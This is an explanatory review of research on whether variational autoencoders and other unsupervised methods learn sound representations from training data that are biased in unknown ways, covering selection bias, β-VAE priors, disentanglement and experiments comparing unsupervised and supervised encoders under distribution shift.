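# Can unsupervised learning find good representations when the training data is biased in unknown ways?

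## Biased data without labels, and how a variational autoencoder learns from it

In unsupervised learning, a model trains on inputs without labels describing what they show. One of its main uses is to find representations. The model summarises each input as a short list of numbers, called latent variables, which people or other programs then use instead of the raw pixels or readings. A good representation captures the factors of variation, which are the properties that vary in the process behind the data, such as an object's size, colour or position. However, what the model learns depends on which inputs were collected, and their distribution may differ from that of the data the representation will be used on. This difference is called training distribution bias, and its size and even its direction are usually unknown.

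A student project at MIT, *Recovering Latent Variables with VAEs despite Training Bias*, illustrates the problem with cartoon rivers. A program draws each river step by step, turning left or right with equal probability at each step. Suppose a variational autoencoder (VAE), a standard unsupervised model, is trained instead on drawings from a program that turns right with probability 0.9. The question is whether the VAE will still learn latent variables that describe how a river bends, or will treat the few left bends as noise. The latent variables need not be perfect to be useful. In the lecture example behind the project, a VAE learned a useful latent variable for the river's overall curvature, though it did not recover the separate turns.

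### What one sample cannot reveal

Let p(x) stand for the distribution of inputs in the world where the representation is to work, and let w(x) be the probability that an input x, once it occurs there, ends up in the training set. The training data then follow

p_train(x) = w(x) p(x) / κ

where κ, the average of w over p, only rescales the product so that the probabilities sum to one. Sun and Wang (2006), in *Sieve estimates for biased survival data*, use this formula for survival times in medicine, but it applies just as well to rivers. If w is the same for every input, the training distribution equals p. Otherwise a model that fits the training data well has fitted w(x)p(x), which is something else.

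Anyone who knew w could divide it out. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) shows that this recovers p exactly, as long as every input that can occur has a nonzero selection probability. If w is unknown, one sample is not enough to recover p. Sun and Wang argue that if we multiply w by a positive function h, divide p by h, and rescale the new p so that it remains a distribution, the product of the two changes only by a constant factor. The new pair therefore gives the data the same likelihood as the old pair, so no statistical procedure can distinguish them from those data alone.

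Suppose the training set contains 900 drawings of right river bends and 100 of left ones. Perhaps rivers bend both ways equally often, but right bends were nine times as likely to be collected. Perhaps 90% of bends go right and the collection is fair. Or perhaps 99% go right, but a collector who wanted variety was eleven times as likely to include a left bend. All three explanations predict a training set with 90% right bends, so even a million more drawings from the same source wouldn't help us tell which is correct.

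Sun and Wang name two solutions. One is to assume that w or p has a known mathematical form with a few unknown parameters, and the other is to obtain a second sample, collected differently, that overlaps with the first. Assuming a form for both may still fail. If p is proportional to e^(at) and w to e^(−bt), the data determine only the difference a − b. Real selection also rarely follows a simple formula. *Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (2019) notes that in many practical situations the mechanism is far too complex for the weights to be derived.

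Researchers in Michigan gathered data on patients with scleroderma, a rare disease, and found that people diagnosed in 1980–1985 had lived significantly longer than people diagnosed in 1986–1991, even though medical care should have improved. According to Sun and Wang, hospital records did not always go back to 1980 and doctors did not always remember patients from long ago, so patients from the early years who were still alive were more likely to be included than those who had died. The survival times alone don't reveal this bias. The researchers noticed it because the result conflicted with what they knew about medicine, and because they knew how the data had been collected.

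A model that trains without labels has no such background knowledge, and the usual theory gives no guarantee about p. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) assumes that the data points are independent samples from a single unchanging distribution, and the "true" distribution in its derivations is whichever one produced the dataset. The model also has no labels that might expose the problem. Somebody who trains a classifier on rivers can break its mistakes down by type and find that they are concentrated among the left-bending ones, although a labelled test set from the same source contains few left bends too. A VAE has only its training objective, which will look normal on new drawings from the same source.

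Lao (2026) argues in *Position* that even when images are unlabelled, whoever collects and filters them decides which patterns are common, rare or absent. A plain web search for "tiger" returns mostly animals in standard poses in the middle of the frame, and a search for "cup" returns many cups whose handles point to the right. A model trained on such pictures picks up this regularity even without labels for handle direction.

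It is hard to say how a dataset is biased, even with other datasets to compare it to. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to tell which of three large web datasets an image came from. It was right for 84.7% of images outside its training set, while guessing would give 33.3%. As a control, they split one dataset at random into pretend datasets, and the network could only memorise individual images. They also trained a model without labels on the pooled images, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on its features. The classifier named the right dataset about 78% of the time, so features learned without labels also reflect how the images were collected.

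Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that much of the signal distinguishing the datasets is image resolution. The datasets differ in native resolution, and resizing everything to a common format leaves traces that a network can exploit, even in computer-generated patterns with no content. They then clustered the images by features from DINOv2, a model trained to give the same output for differently cropped and resized versions of a picture, and the clusters matched the datasets hardly better than chance. This is weaker evidence of similar content than it seems, because clustering sorts images by their most prominent differences, and two collections can hold the same kinds of scene in rather different proportions without falling into separate clusters. The amount of bias in content therefore remains unknown. Even a perfect comparison would only establish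 that the collections differ from one another, not which of them represents the world most accurately.

### Four kinds of bias

Much of the experimental work uses dSprites, a set of simple drawings of a figure whose shape, size, orientation and position, and in some versions colour, are controlled by a program. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, describe such data by lists of attributes and assume that collections differ only in how often each combination of attributes occurs. A red heart, for example, looks the same in every collection. In terms of the selection formula, this means that w depends on an input only through its factors of variation. Biases then differ in how w changes the distribution of those factors, except for one kind of bias that the formula does not cover.

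In the mildest case, some values are rare, for example when there are a handful of red figures among thousands of blue ones, or 100 left bends among 1,000. The weight w is small but not zero for these inputs, so they remain in the support of the training distribution, the set of values or combinations that occur with non-zero probability. A large enough sample will contain plenty of them.

The problem is worse when some combinations are missing. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, removed from dSprites every square in the right half of the picture. The training data still had squares on the left, and hearts and ellipses on the right, so every value was present and only the combination of "square" and "right" was missing. Here w is zero. More data from the same source would never include a square on the right, so the model can encounter one only in out-of-distribution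 (OOD) data, meaning test data drawn from a different distribution than the training data. Wiles and colleagues also study a more drastic gap, in which a whole value is absent, for instance when there is no red figure of any shape.

Factors may also be correlated. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that tall people tend to have long feet. A dataset can include many examples of every height and every foot length and still contain very few tall people with small feet. As the correlation gets stronger, some combinations go missing entirely. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a dataset in which every square is red, every ellipse is yellow and every heart is blue, so six of the nine possible pairings never occur.

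The remaining kind is contamination, where some points do not belong in the data at all. Statisticians usually write it in the form named after Peter Huber, which *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* (2025) also uses:

P = (1 − ε)F + εQ

A share 1 − ε of the data comes from the distribution of interest F, and a share ε comes from an arbitrary distribution Q. This does not fit the selection formula, because Q may produce something to which p gives no probability, such as a photograph of a cow among the rivers, and no choice of w can create it. Akrami and Joshi (2019), in *Robust Variational Autoencoder*, warn that outliers can severely degrade a learned representation. Giving less weight to unusual points could reduce the damage, but it is a problem where rare values matter, because from the sample alone a left bend in a collection of right bends also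 looks unusual.

Real datasets mix these kinds of bias. Jeon and colleagues compared more than 100,000 models on data with one shift or several at once. Several shifts typically hurt performance more than one, but when one shift was much harder than the others, it tended to cause most of the harm. Nearly all of the models were image classifiers trained with labels, so the finding only suggests that VAEs may have the same problem.

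### How a variational autoencoder works

A VAE consists of two neural networks that train together. The encoder takes an input x and returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent variable. These define a Gaussian distribution, q(z|x), over latent values z that would suit the input. The model then samples a value from this distribution by drawing standard Gaussian noise and computing z = μ + σ × noise. Kingma and Welling call this the reparameterisation trick. Because the noise comes from outside the network, training can pass corrections back through the sampling step to the encoder.

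The decoder takes z and returns a distribution p(x|z) over inputs. For a black-and-white drawing, this gives the probability of ink at each pixel. The prior, p(z), is a distribution over latent values that the designer usually fixes before training. In the standard model, the latent variables are independent under the prior, and each is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. To generate a new drawing, one samples z from the prior and runs the decoder.

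Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log-probability that the model gives to the data. That requires adding up the contributions of all possible values of z, which is out of reach for neural networks. Kingma and Welling get round the difficulty with an identity:

log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and p(z|x) is the exact distribution of latent values for x implied by the decoder and the prior together. The divergence is never negative, so the ELBO cannot exceed log p(x), which is why it is called the evidence lower bound. Maximising the ELBO makes the generative part of the model fit the data better and brings the encoder's distribution closer to p(z|x).

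Written out, and with a weight β on its second term, the objective for one input is

L(x) = E_q(z|x)[ log p(x|z) ] − β KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term is the expected log-likelihood of the reconstruction, which is high when the decoder can rebuild x from the sampled z. The second term penalizes the encoding's divergence from the prior. For a single latent variable, this divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. An encoding with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 specifies the latent value quite precisely and has a divergence of about 3.8. Such encodings increase the objective only if they improve the reconstruction term by more than β times their divergence. If no encoding does, the encoder outputs the prior for every input and the latent variable carries no information, which researchers call posterior collapse.

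Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE. *Beta-VAE* (Higgins et al., 2017) made this weight adjustable. A larger β limits how much information passes from the encoder to the decoder, and according to *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), it also encourages different latent variables to encode different factors of variation. The objective is still a lower bound on log p(x) when β is above 1, though a looser one, but this is not guaranteed when β is below 1.

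All this concerns a single input. Training maximises the average of L(x) over the dataset, and this is where the bias comes in. By the selection formula,

average of L(x) under p_train = (1/κ) × average of w(x) L(x) under p

so training on the biased sample amounts to training on the world with every input counted in proportion to its unknown weight. In the river data, right bends as a group count nine times as much as left bends. An input with w(x) = 0 does not count at all. The prior, on the other hand, stays where the designer put it, whatever the sample looks like. Some researchers look to it for protection on that account. Wiles and colleagues state the hope in general terms: given a good guess of the true prior, the learned representation would not depend on how often each attribute occurred in training.

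### Disentangled and entangled representations

The usual ideal in this literature is a disentangled representation, in which each latent variable tracks one factor of variation. A representation is entangled if its latent variables mix several factors. Träuble and colleagues define disentanglement precisely, using the function that maps the true factors to the latent variables. The matrix of this function's partial derivatives records how much each latent variable responds to each factor. The representation is disentangled if that matrix is diagonal when the latent variables are suitably ordered. For example, a change in foot length then moves one latent variable, and a change in height moves another.

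A looser usage of "disentanglement" allows several latent variables to encode one factor, provided that none of them also encodes another. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, mostly set this usage aside because they would have to search every subset of latent variables to find where a factor is encoded.

A representation can be useful without being disentangled. Suppose one latent variable holds height plus foot length and another holds height minus foot length. This representation is entangled in either sense of the word, but adding the two variables and halving the result gives the exact height.

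### When a representation should copy the bias

It can be reasonable for a representation to reflect the correlations in its training data. If height and foot length go together in every example, a single variable for "size" summarises both economically. Träuble and colleagues take this argument seriously. Maximising the likelihood means matching the training distribution, correlations included, and a model that does so can generate new examples of the same sort. For somebody who wants to model an archive as it stands, or to produce more data like it, reproducing its bias makes the model more accurate. Lao discusses a practical example. Photographs on the web tend to centre their subject, and methods that exploit this have done very well. Lao agrees that exploiting such regularities is often sensible and asks only that authors say which ones their method needs.

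Träuble and colleagues give three reasons why a representation should not copy correlations in its training data. First, conditions may shift, as when the data cover one sex and a narrow range of ages but the representation is then used for other people. Second, someone may want to vary one factor alone, for example to see what a person would look like with longer feet and the same height, which is impossible with a single "size" variable. Third, copying can make decisions about people unfair. If a protected attribute such as sex correlates with something relevant to a decision, a latent variable that mixes the two can let the attribute influence the decision unnoticed.

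None of these reasons applies when the representation will only be used on data from the same source and nobody needs to adjust single factors or keep a protected attribute out of a decision. When they do apply and the factors are correlated, disentangling them may make the model fit the data less closely. A correlation that comes from how bodies grow looks the same in the data as one that comes from which people visited the clinic, for the reason that Sun and Wang give. Somebody therefore has to decide which regularities the representation should keep, based on how the data were collected or what the representation is for.

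### Three tests of robustness

The claim that a VAE is robust to biased data may refer to what information the encoder keeps, what the decoder can generate, or what a linear head can extract from the representation. A model can be robust in one of these senses but not another.

We can test the encoder by checking whether the latent variables still distinguish inputs that differ in the factor of interest, such as a left-bending river and a right-bending one. When some combinations of factors are missing from the training data, a stricter test is whether the encoder places a new combination where its factors imply it should be. Montero and colleagues call a failure of this test encoder error. Mahon and colleagues test the encoder without using a decoder. They train a classifier on the encodings of blue squares, blue circles and yellow squares, then test whether it can identify yellow circles.

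Montero and colleagues call it a decoder error when the latent values are right but the picture is wrong. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) isolates this error by using no encoder. Networks received the correct horizontal and vertical coordinates of a spot and had to draw it. For pairs of coordinates well outside the training region, they drew several spots instead of one, so correct and fully disentangled inputs were not enough. What a decoder can generate also differs from what it usually generates. If a VAE fits the biased rivers perfectly, nine in ten samples from its prior will bend right, but it may still draw a flawless left bend from the appropriate latent value.

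Many experiments evaluate only reconstructions, which depend on both the encoder and the decoder. A correct reconstruction of an unfamiliar input shows that both networks handled it, but a bad one doesn't show whether the encoder, the decoder or both failed.

A linear head is a linear classifier trained on the frozen representation. If it can predict a factor, the encoder has kept that factor. But the encoder can also keep a factor that a linear head can't predict. Mahon and colleagues give the example of a factor that is the exclusive-or of two latent variables, meaning it is present when exactly one of them is on. The two variables determine the factor completely, but no linear classifier can predict it from them.

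In Wiles and colleagues' setup, a head trained on the biased sample learns the relation between latent variables and labels in that sample, so it may do badly on other data even when the representation is sound. A fair test of the representation therefore trains the head on balanced data. The result can also depend on which test is used. The MIT project fitted a linear map between true and learned variables and separately compared decoded images with the correct ones, and the apparent relation between β and bias reversed in the comparison that used the decoder.

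## The view that a stronger prior protects the representation

A VAE's fixed prior is usually factorised, meaning that its latent variables are independent of one another. If that independence can counteract bias in the training distribution, a higher β should make the representation more robust, because it gives the prior more weight.

### Why independence might undo a bias

Ridgeway (2016), in *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning*, gives an example with four shapes in four colours. When all sixteen combinations occur equally often, shape and colour are independent. If one combination is missing, say red squares, shape and colour become dependent, even though the shapes and colours themselves are unchanged. Ridgeway suggests that a method with a built-in preference for independent factors can learn a better representation from such a sample.

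Suppose that one latent variable in a VAE holds the shape and another holds the colour. Under the factorised prior, the value for "square" is as probable with "red" as with any other colour, so the prior has no gap where the red squares should be. A red square that turns up after training might therefore have a place among the latent values, and the decoder may be able to generate one from those values.

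The same property does harm when a dependence is real. Ridgeway points out that facial hair and sex are correlated in the world, and that a representation that treats them as independent makes a bearded woman as likely as a bearded man. The argument therefore favours a factorised prior only when the dependence comes from how the data were collected. It was also untested in 2016, since none of the papers in Ridgeway's survey had considered sampling bias.

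Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed how β enters into this. They split the divergence from a factorised prior, averaged over the training set, into three parts:

average KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) = I(x; z) + KL( q(z) ‖ ∏ q(z_j) ) + Σ KL( q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j) )

Here q(z) is the distribution of encodings over the whole training set, and q(z_j) is the same for a single latent variable. The first part is the mutual information between inputs and latent variables, which measures how much the encoding reveals about the input. The second is the total correlation, which is zero when the latent variables are independent. The third measures how far each latent variable, taken alone, departs from its prior. Chen and colleagues credit the second part for the success of β-VAEs at disentangling. But β multiplies all three parts, so raising it to get more independence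 also increases the penalty on mutual information.

### Early evidence from withheld combinations

In *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), Higgins, Matthey and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested VAEs on combinations of factors that were missing from training. They started with 737,280 drawings of hearts, ovals and squares that varied in size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. They then removed certain combinations, such as small squares in any position or rotation, which left about 55% of the drawings. Every value of each factor still appeared in the training data. They trained VAEs with β = 4 and with β = 0 on the remaining drawings.

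The test used pairs of drawings that differed in one factor. A linear classifier received the absolute differences between the two drawings' latent means and had to name the factor that had changed. This is easy when each factor changes its own latent variables and hard when every factor changes all of them. On the removed combinations, the VAE with β = 4 did well and the one with β = 0 did significantly worse.

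The result fits the argument, but β = 0 is a weak baseline because it removes the prior from the objective. The comparison suggests that some weight on the prior is better than none, but it doesn't show whether β = 4 handles missing combinations better than the ordinary β = 1. The model with β = 0 was entangled even when it trained on the full dataset, so its low score may have little to do with the missing drawings. Higgins and colleagues also evaluated ten random starts three times each and discarded the lower half of the scores, so their figures describe what a model can achieve in a good run.

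Two other experiments in the same paper limit the claim further. In one, Higgins and colleagues sampled the values of the factors more sparsely, so that neighbouring drawings differed more. This reduced disentanglement at β = 4, and further tuning did not remove the effect. In the other, they drew an "amoeba" with four arms whose lengths were coupled in pairs. Each arm took every length, but a long third arm never occurred with a short fourth one. The VAE learned latent variables for the two couplings, not for the four separate arms. Higgins and colleagues wanted the model to pick up such regularities and counted this as a success. Someone who suspects that the coupling is an accident of data collection would count it as a failure, because the prior was supposed to keep such accidents out of the representation.

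The formula from Chen and colleagues may explain why the outcomes differ. Unlike the prior, the total correlation depends on the sample, because q(z) is an average over the training data. Suppose two latent variables record shape and colour exactly. If all sixteen combinations are equally common, their total correlation is zero. If one combination is missing, it is about 0.07 bits, so the penalty for a disentangled encoding is still small compared with the 2 bits needed to specify a shape. If each shape appears only in its own colour, the total correlation is 2 bits, and the objective favours a single latent variable for both. Raising β then increases the pressure to mix the factors. By this reasoning, a factorised prior can help when the factors are slightly dependent but does harm when the dependence is strong.

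The prior is also probably not the main cause of disentanglement. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) reports that a higher β reduces the total correlation of latent values sampled from the encoder but substantially increases the total correlation of their means, which people usually use as the representation. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) compares VAEs with normalising flows, another family of generative models, which face the same pressure towards independence but don't share the VAE's tendency to disentangle. The paper attributes this tendency to the prior together with the form of the encoder's distribution, which encourages different latent variables to have locally orthogonal effects.

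### The MIT experiment

The student project *Recovering Latent Variables with VAEs despite Training Bias* varied both β and the size of a known bias. Its images are 3 by 3 grids of squares that are 7 by 7 pixels each. For each square, a program draws a number t from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), converts t to a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The program then adds Gaussian noise with variance 0.25 to the image. Dark and bright squares are equally common when μ = 0, and the images become whiter as μ grows. The author used values of μ from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5 and trained VAEs with different values of β for 10,000 steps each.

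All models were tested on the same 3⁹ = 19,683 noiseless images, one for every combination of squares with a brightness of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. These images are extremely different from the training data at μ = 5, where a given square has a brightness of 0.5 or less about three times in ten million.

The author then fitted a linear map from the nine true factors to the learned latent variables, because a VAE may learn the right factors in a different order or mixed by a rotation. The first measure is the mean squared error of this map, used as a stand-in for mutual information. The second is the mean squared error between the correct image and the image decoded from the mapped latent values.

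The models recovered the true factors almost completely when β and μ were both low. Recovery got worse as μ grew, and decoders trained on very white images learned to output white regardless of the latent values. Heat maps of both measures over β and μ show diagonal bands of similar scores, so the effect of the bias seems to depend on β. The two measures implied opposite relations between β and bias, which the author could not explain. The author concluded that regularisation may help against biases of a particular form, but called for validation and further experiments.

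The diagonal bands don't fully support this conclusion. They would also appear if a high β and a weak signal both pushed latent variables towards posterior collapse, in which case raising β would make a biased model worse. The signal does weaken as μ grows, because the sigmoid flattens. At μ = 0, 95% of squares have a brightness between 0.12 and 0.88, while at μ = 5 the range is 0.95 to 1.00. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of seeing few dark squares from the effect of seeing hardly any variation in brightness.

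The author suspected that the models with β above 1 had not finished training, since every model stopped after the same number of steps. For comparison, Bozkurt, Brooks and colleagues (2019), in *Rate-Regularization and Generalization in VAEs*, trained theirs for 257,000 iterations, though on richer images. But more training might not have helped at high β. Vu, Wan and Wei (2026), in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, studied a linear VAE that also learns the noise level of its decoder. They proved that for any β above 1, repeated updates shrink the encoder's response to the input by a factor of β each time, until the latent variables carry no information about the input. In deep networks the decline was more gradual. After 150,000 steps on three image datasets without sampling bias, disentanglement scores peaked at intermediate β and fell at high β.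 Sikka, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE*, also found that the true factors are easiest to infer at some finite β.

The first measure has a more basic problem because it predicts the learned latent variables from the true factors, rather than the true factors from the latent variables. A collapsed latent variable has a mean of 0 for every image. If the author fitted the map to the means, predicting 0 every time gives no error, so the collapse looks like perfect recovery. If the author fitted it to sampled values, the error is about 1, because the samples are pure noise with variance 1. The author does not specify which they used. With means, a model could lose eight of the nine squares and still score perfectly, as long as its one working latent variable tracked the ninth. The author reports a score of 0.1121 for an untrained VAE, but this is hard to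 use as a baseline, because an encoder can get a small error by giving nearly the same output for every image. A linear head that predicts the true factors from the latent variables would have avoided the problem.

The second measure penalises lost information, but it also rises with μ for a reason unrelated to the representation. A decoder that ignores its input and always outputs the average training image has a mean squared error on the test set of about 0.11 at μ = 0, where that image is mid-grey. At μ = 5 the image is almost white and the error is about 0.35, although both models have learned equally little about individual squares. If the first measure rewarded collapse while the second penalised it, they could well give conflicting results about β, but the published details are not enough to confirm this.

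Even the strength of the regularisation is uncertain, because the write-up does not state the decoder's variance. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) shows that β controls the variance of the decoder's likelihood. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance s², the reconstruction term is −‖x − x̂‖²/(2s²) plus a constant, where x̂ is the decoded image. Dividing the objective by β does not change which model is best, and gives an ordinary VAE with variance βs². So β = 4 with a variance of 0.25 is the same model as β = 1 with a variance of 1. Without the decoder's variance, the write-up's values of β can't be compared with those in other studies.

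Finally, the experiment does not test the argument about independence, because the nine squares are independent of one another at every value of μ. The bias only shifts them all in the same direction, and the prior cannot correct that shift. If a latent variable encodes t − μ, its distribution over the training set is exactly the standard Gaussian, so it matches the prior just as well at μ = 5 as at μ = 0. Bozkurt and colleagues point out more generally that the first layer of an encoder or decoder can absorb any change in the prior's mean and variance.

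The experiment still provides evidence that VAEs recover the factors less well as this kind of bias grows, and that the size of the decline depends on β. It does not establish that a higher β helps.

### Other tests of β on biased samples

Chen and colleagues had already tried a bias that does make factors dependent, using computer-generated faces that varied only in two angles of pose. They sampled the faces from four distributions: one that was uniform, one that favoured some angles but kept the two independent, one that made them dependent but uncorrelated, and one that made them correlated. The bias was mild, with the most likely image only four times as likely as the least likely. Training could produce a disentangled model under all four distributions, but was less likely to do so overall when the sampling was biased. The β-TCVAE, which puts extra weight only on the total correlation,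 did better than the β-VAE in every case. This supports a narrower version of the argument, in which pressure towards independence helps as long as it does not also increase the penalty on the information the representation carries.

Stronger correlations in the training data were harder to overcome. Träuble and colleagues found that the correlated pair of factors stayed much more entangled than other pairs in all the models they trained. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) reports that adding a loss term helped β-VAEs, and helped them more as the training correlation grew. The term encourages only that every combination of latent values be possible, not that the latents be independent.

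*Disentangled Deep Smoothed Bootstrap for Fair Imbalanced Regression* (2025) reports that the standard deviation σ a β-VAE assigns to an encoding is larger for rare values, so the model encodes them less precisely than common ones. Like earlier work, the paper says the standard model does not suit imbalanced data.

Bozkurt and colleagues ran the largest test, with more than 6,000 VAEs, many of them trained on images of a J-shaped figure that varied in colour, size, rotation and position. In one condition, the researchers divided the space of five factors like a checkerboard and trained only on the "black" cells. Every value of every factor remained equally common, but half of the combinations were missing. They tried twelve values of β between 0.001 and 5. Lowering β usually improved the reconstruction of unseen images, including those from the missing cells. The main exceptions were small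 networks trained on sparse data, for which an intermediate β was best. In larger networks, reconstructions of new images resembled memorised training examples when β was high, the opposite of what one would expect if the prior prevented overfitting.

Testing by reconstruction favours models with a lower β, because they give reconstruction more weight during training. Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022) used linear heads instead in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*. They trained VAEs on random tenths of two datasets, dSprites and a set of photographs of objects held by a robot arm, so every test image was a new combination of familiar values. Then they trained a head for each factor on a few hundred labelled training images. On dSprites, predictions for new combinations got worse as β increased, and β = 0 was best in most cases. Raising only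 the penalty on total correlation had the same effect, which also counts against the narrower version of the argument. Disentanglement scores mostly rose with β, but models with higher scores did not generalise better.

This seems to contradict Higgins and colleagues, who also tested β = 0 on similar drawings and found it clearly inferior. The samples may explain part of the difference. Higgins and colleagues removed whole blocks of combinations and covered the rest densely, whereas Xu and colleagues kept a thin random selection that favoured no combination, which tests sparse data more than bias. The tasks also differed. Higgins and colleagues used a classifier to identify which factor had changed between two images, while Xu and colleagues predicted a factor's value from a single image. An entangled representation can fail the first task and pass the second, since a linear model can separate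 mixed factors if the information is still there. A high β can have the reverse effect, keeping the factors apart while making their values too imprecise to read.

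## The view that learning without labels is sturdier than learning with them

Raising β did not reliably protect VAEs from biased data, but VAEs also train without labels, which may itself help. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) argue in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* that it does. When two features of an input predict its label equally well, a classifier needs only one. It may learn the easier one, even if that feature correlates with the label only because of how the data was collected, and then fail on data where the correlation is absent. An unsupervised objective rewards the model for describing the input itself, so both features remain useful to encode.

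Later research supports this argument's claims about supervised learning. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a network that must learn an exclusive-or while a simpler feature also predicts the label in the training data. The simpler feature eventually suppresses the relevant one. *Lifelong Representations* (2026), a survey of vision models that keep learning from new data, reports that the deeper layers of supervised networks tend to compress their representations into fewer and fewer dimensions. Self-supervised networks, which train on targets made from the inputs, seem to use more dimensions.

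The claim about unsupervised learning is less well supported. A VAE's loss also favors leaving features out, because every detail the model encodes adds to the divergence from the prior.

### When one feature gives away the label

Shi and colleagues compared eight methods: four autoencoders, three self-supervised methods and an ordinary supervised network. The autoencoders were a plain autoencoder, which reconstructs its input and has no prior; a VAE; a β-VAE; and an importance-weighted autoencoder, a VAE variant with a tighter lower bound on log p(x). The self-supervised methods, SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL, train a network to give similar outputs for two randomly altered versions, or views, of the same image.

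After training each encoder f on biased data, they froze it and fitted two linear heads to its output. One head, c_i, learned from in-distribution (ID) data, which have the same bias as the training set. The other, c_o, learned from OOD data. With acc_i and acc_o for accuracy on ID and OOD test data, they define two quantities:

linear head bias: b = acc_o(f, c_o) − acc_o(f, c_i)

shift sensitivity: s = acc_i(f, c_i) − acc_o(f, c_o)

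The linear head bias is the OOD accuracy gained by retraining the head on OOD data. The shift sensitivity is the drop in accuracy that remains after retraining. Their sum is the total drop in accuracy with the original head.

The clearest test uses MNIST-CIFAR, a dataset that joins a handwritten digit to a photograph in each image. In the training data, a zero always comes with a car and a one with a plane, so two of the four pairings are missing. In the out-of-distribution (OOD) data, the pairings are random. All the methods encoded the digit almost perfectly. For the photograph, where guessing is right half the time, heads retrained on OOD data averaged 86.1% accuracy on the self-supervised encoders and 79.9% on the autoencoders, but only 51.5% on the supervised network.

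The linear head bias was only 0.8 points for the supervised network. Retraining its head gained almost nothing because the representation held hardly any linearly readable information about the photograph. The bias was 34.8 points for the self-supervised methods and 29.3 for the autoencoders. Their encoders had kept the information, and the failure was only in the original heads, which did not use it.

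The prior does not seem to explain the accuracy. The plain autoencoder scored 81.1%, the VAE 79.7% and the β-VAE 78.0%, and the differences are within the margins of error. The comparison also has no untrained encoder, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from learning. Photographs of planes often show a lot of sky, and an encoder might preserve such colour differences without having learned anything about planes or cars.

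Results on the other datasets were more mixed. The table gives Shi and colleagues' OOD accuracies in per cent with the retrained head, followed in brackets by the accuracies with the original head, found by subtracting b from the first figure.

| Dataset and target | VAE | All autoencoders | Self-supervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR, photograph | 79.7 (50.5) | 79.9 (50.6) | 86.1 (51.3) | 51.5 (50.7) |
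| CdSprites, shape | 52.4 (33.5) | 52.5 (33.4) | 82.7 (33.4) | 44.0 (33.3) |
| Camelyon17, cancer | 88.1 (49.1) | 86.9 (55.2) | 89.8 (81.0) | 86.8 (79.4) |
| FMoW, type of site | 21.7 (13.7) | 22.8 (15.5) | 29.6 (22.3) | 35.6 (28.7) |

CdSprites is a coloured version of dSprites in which each of three shapes has its own colour during training. Guessing the shape gives 33.3% accuracy, so the autoencoders' average of 52.5% is only a modest success. (This average leaves out the β-VAE, because β = 1 had worked best on validation data.) Shi and colleagues also weakened the correlation between shape and colour. The autoencoders stayed near 50% even with no correlation, so the bias doesn't explain why shape was hard to read from them. The supervised and self-supervised networks allowed perfect recognition of shape at every weaker correlation tested, up to 0.75. In this dataset, labels did harm only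 when some combinations of shape and colour were missing altogether, rather than just less common.

The other two datasets consist of real images. Camelyon17 contains tissue scans, and the test scans come from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. With retrained heads, the three families were within about three points of one another. FMoW contains satellite images, which the model sorts by type of building or land use. The test images are from later years than the training images, and the scores are for the world region where the model does worst. On FMoW, the supervised network was the most accurate on OOD data and the autoencoders the least. Shi and colleagues suggest that reconstruction wastes capacity on fine visual detail.

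FMoW also shows why low shift sensitivity is not enough. Sensitivity was 5.0 points for the autoencoders and 37.7 for the supervised network, but the autoencoders had little accuracy to lose. They scored about 28% on ID data, against about 73% for the supervised network, which was still more accurate after its much larger drop.

Shi and colleagues then added a stronger bias to the real images by choosing which labels came from which place. In the extreme version of Camelyon17, all healthy tissue came from two hospitals and all cancerous tissue from a third. With retrained heads, the VAE reached 86.0% and the supervised network 73.4%, which again supports the argument about perfect correlation. In the extreme version of FMoW, the supervised network fell to 25.7%, slightly below the self-supervised average of 26.9%, but the VAE reached only 16.6%.

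### The labels behind the comparison

The figures in brackets are much less favourable to unsupervised learning. With their original heads, all three families were at or near chance on MNIST-CIFAR and CdSprites. On Camelyon17, the VAE with a classifier fitted to the same biased scans scored 49.1%, about chance, while the supervised network scored 79.4%.

This also explains why an earlier study by Joshua Robinson and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that contrastive methods such as SimCLR cannot avoid this kind of shortcut. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study not retraining the head on OOD data. Both conclusions can be right, because Shi and colleagues' is about the encoder, while the earlier study's is about the encoder and head together.

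Retraining the head requires labelled examples from outside the training distribution. For Camelyon17 and FMoW, Shi and colleagues used a tenth of the original out-of-distribution (OOD) test set and chose each model's settings by accuracy on a separate labelled OOD set. If the bias is unknown, such data may not exist, though a few labels can sometimes be enough for a repair.
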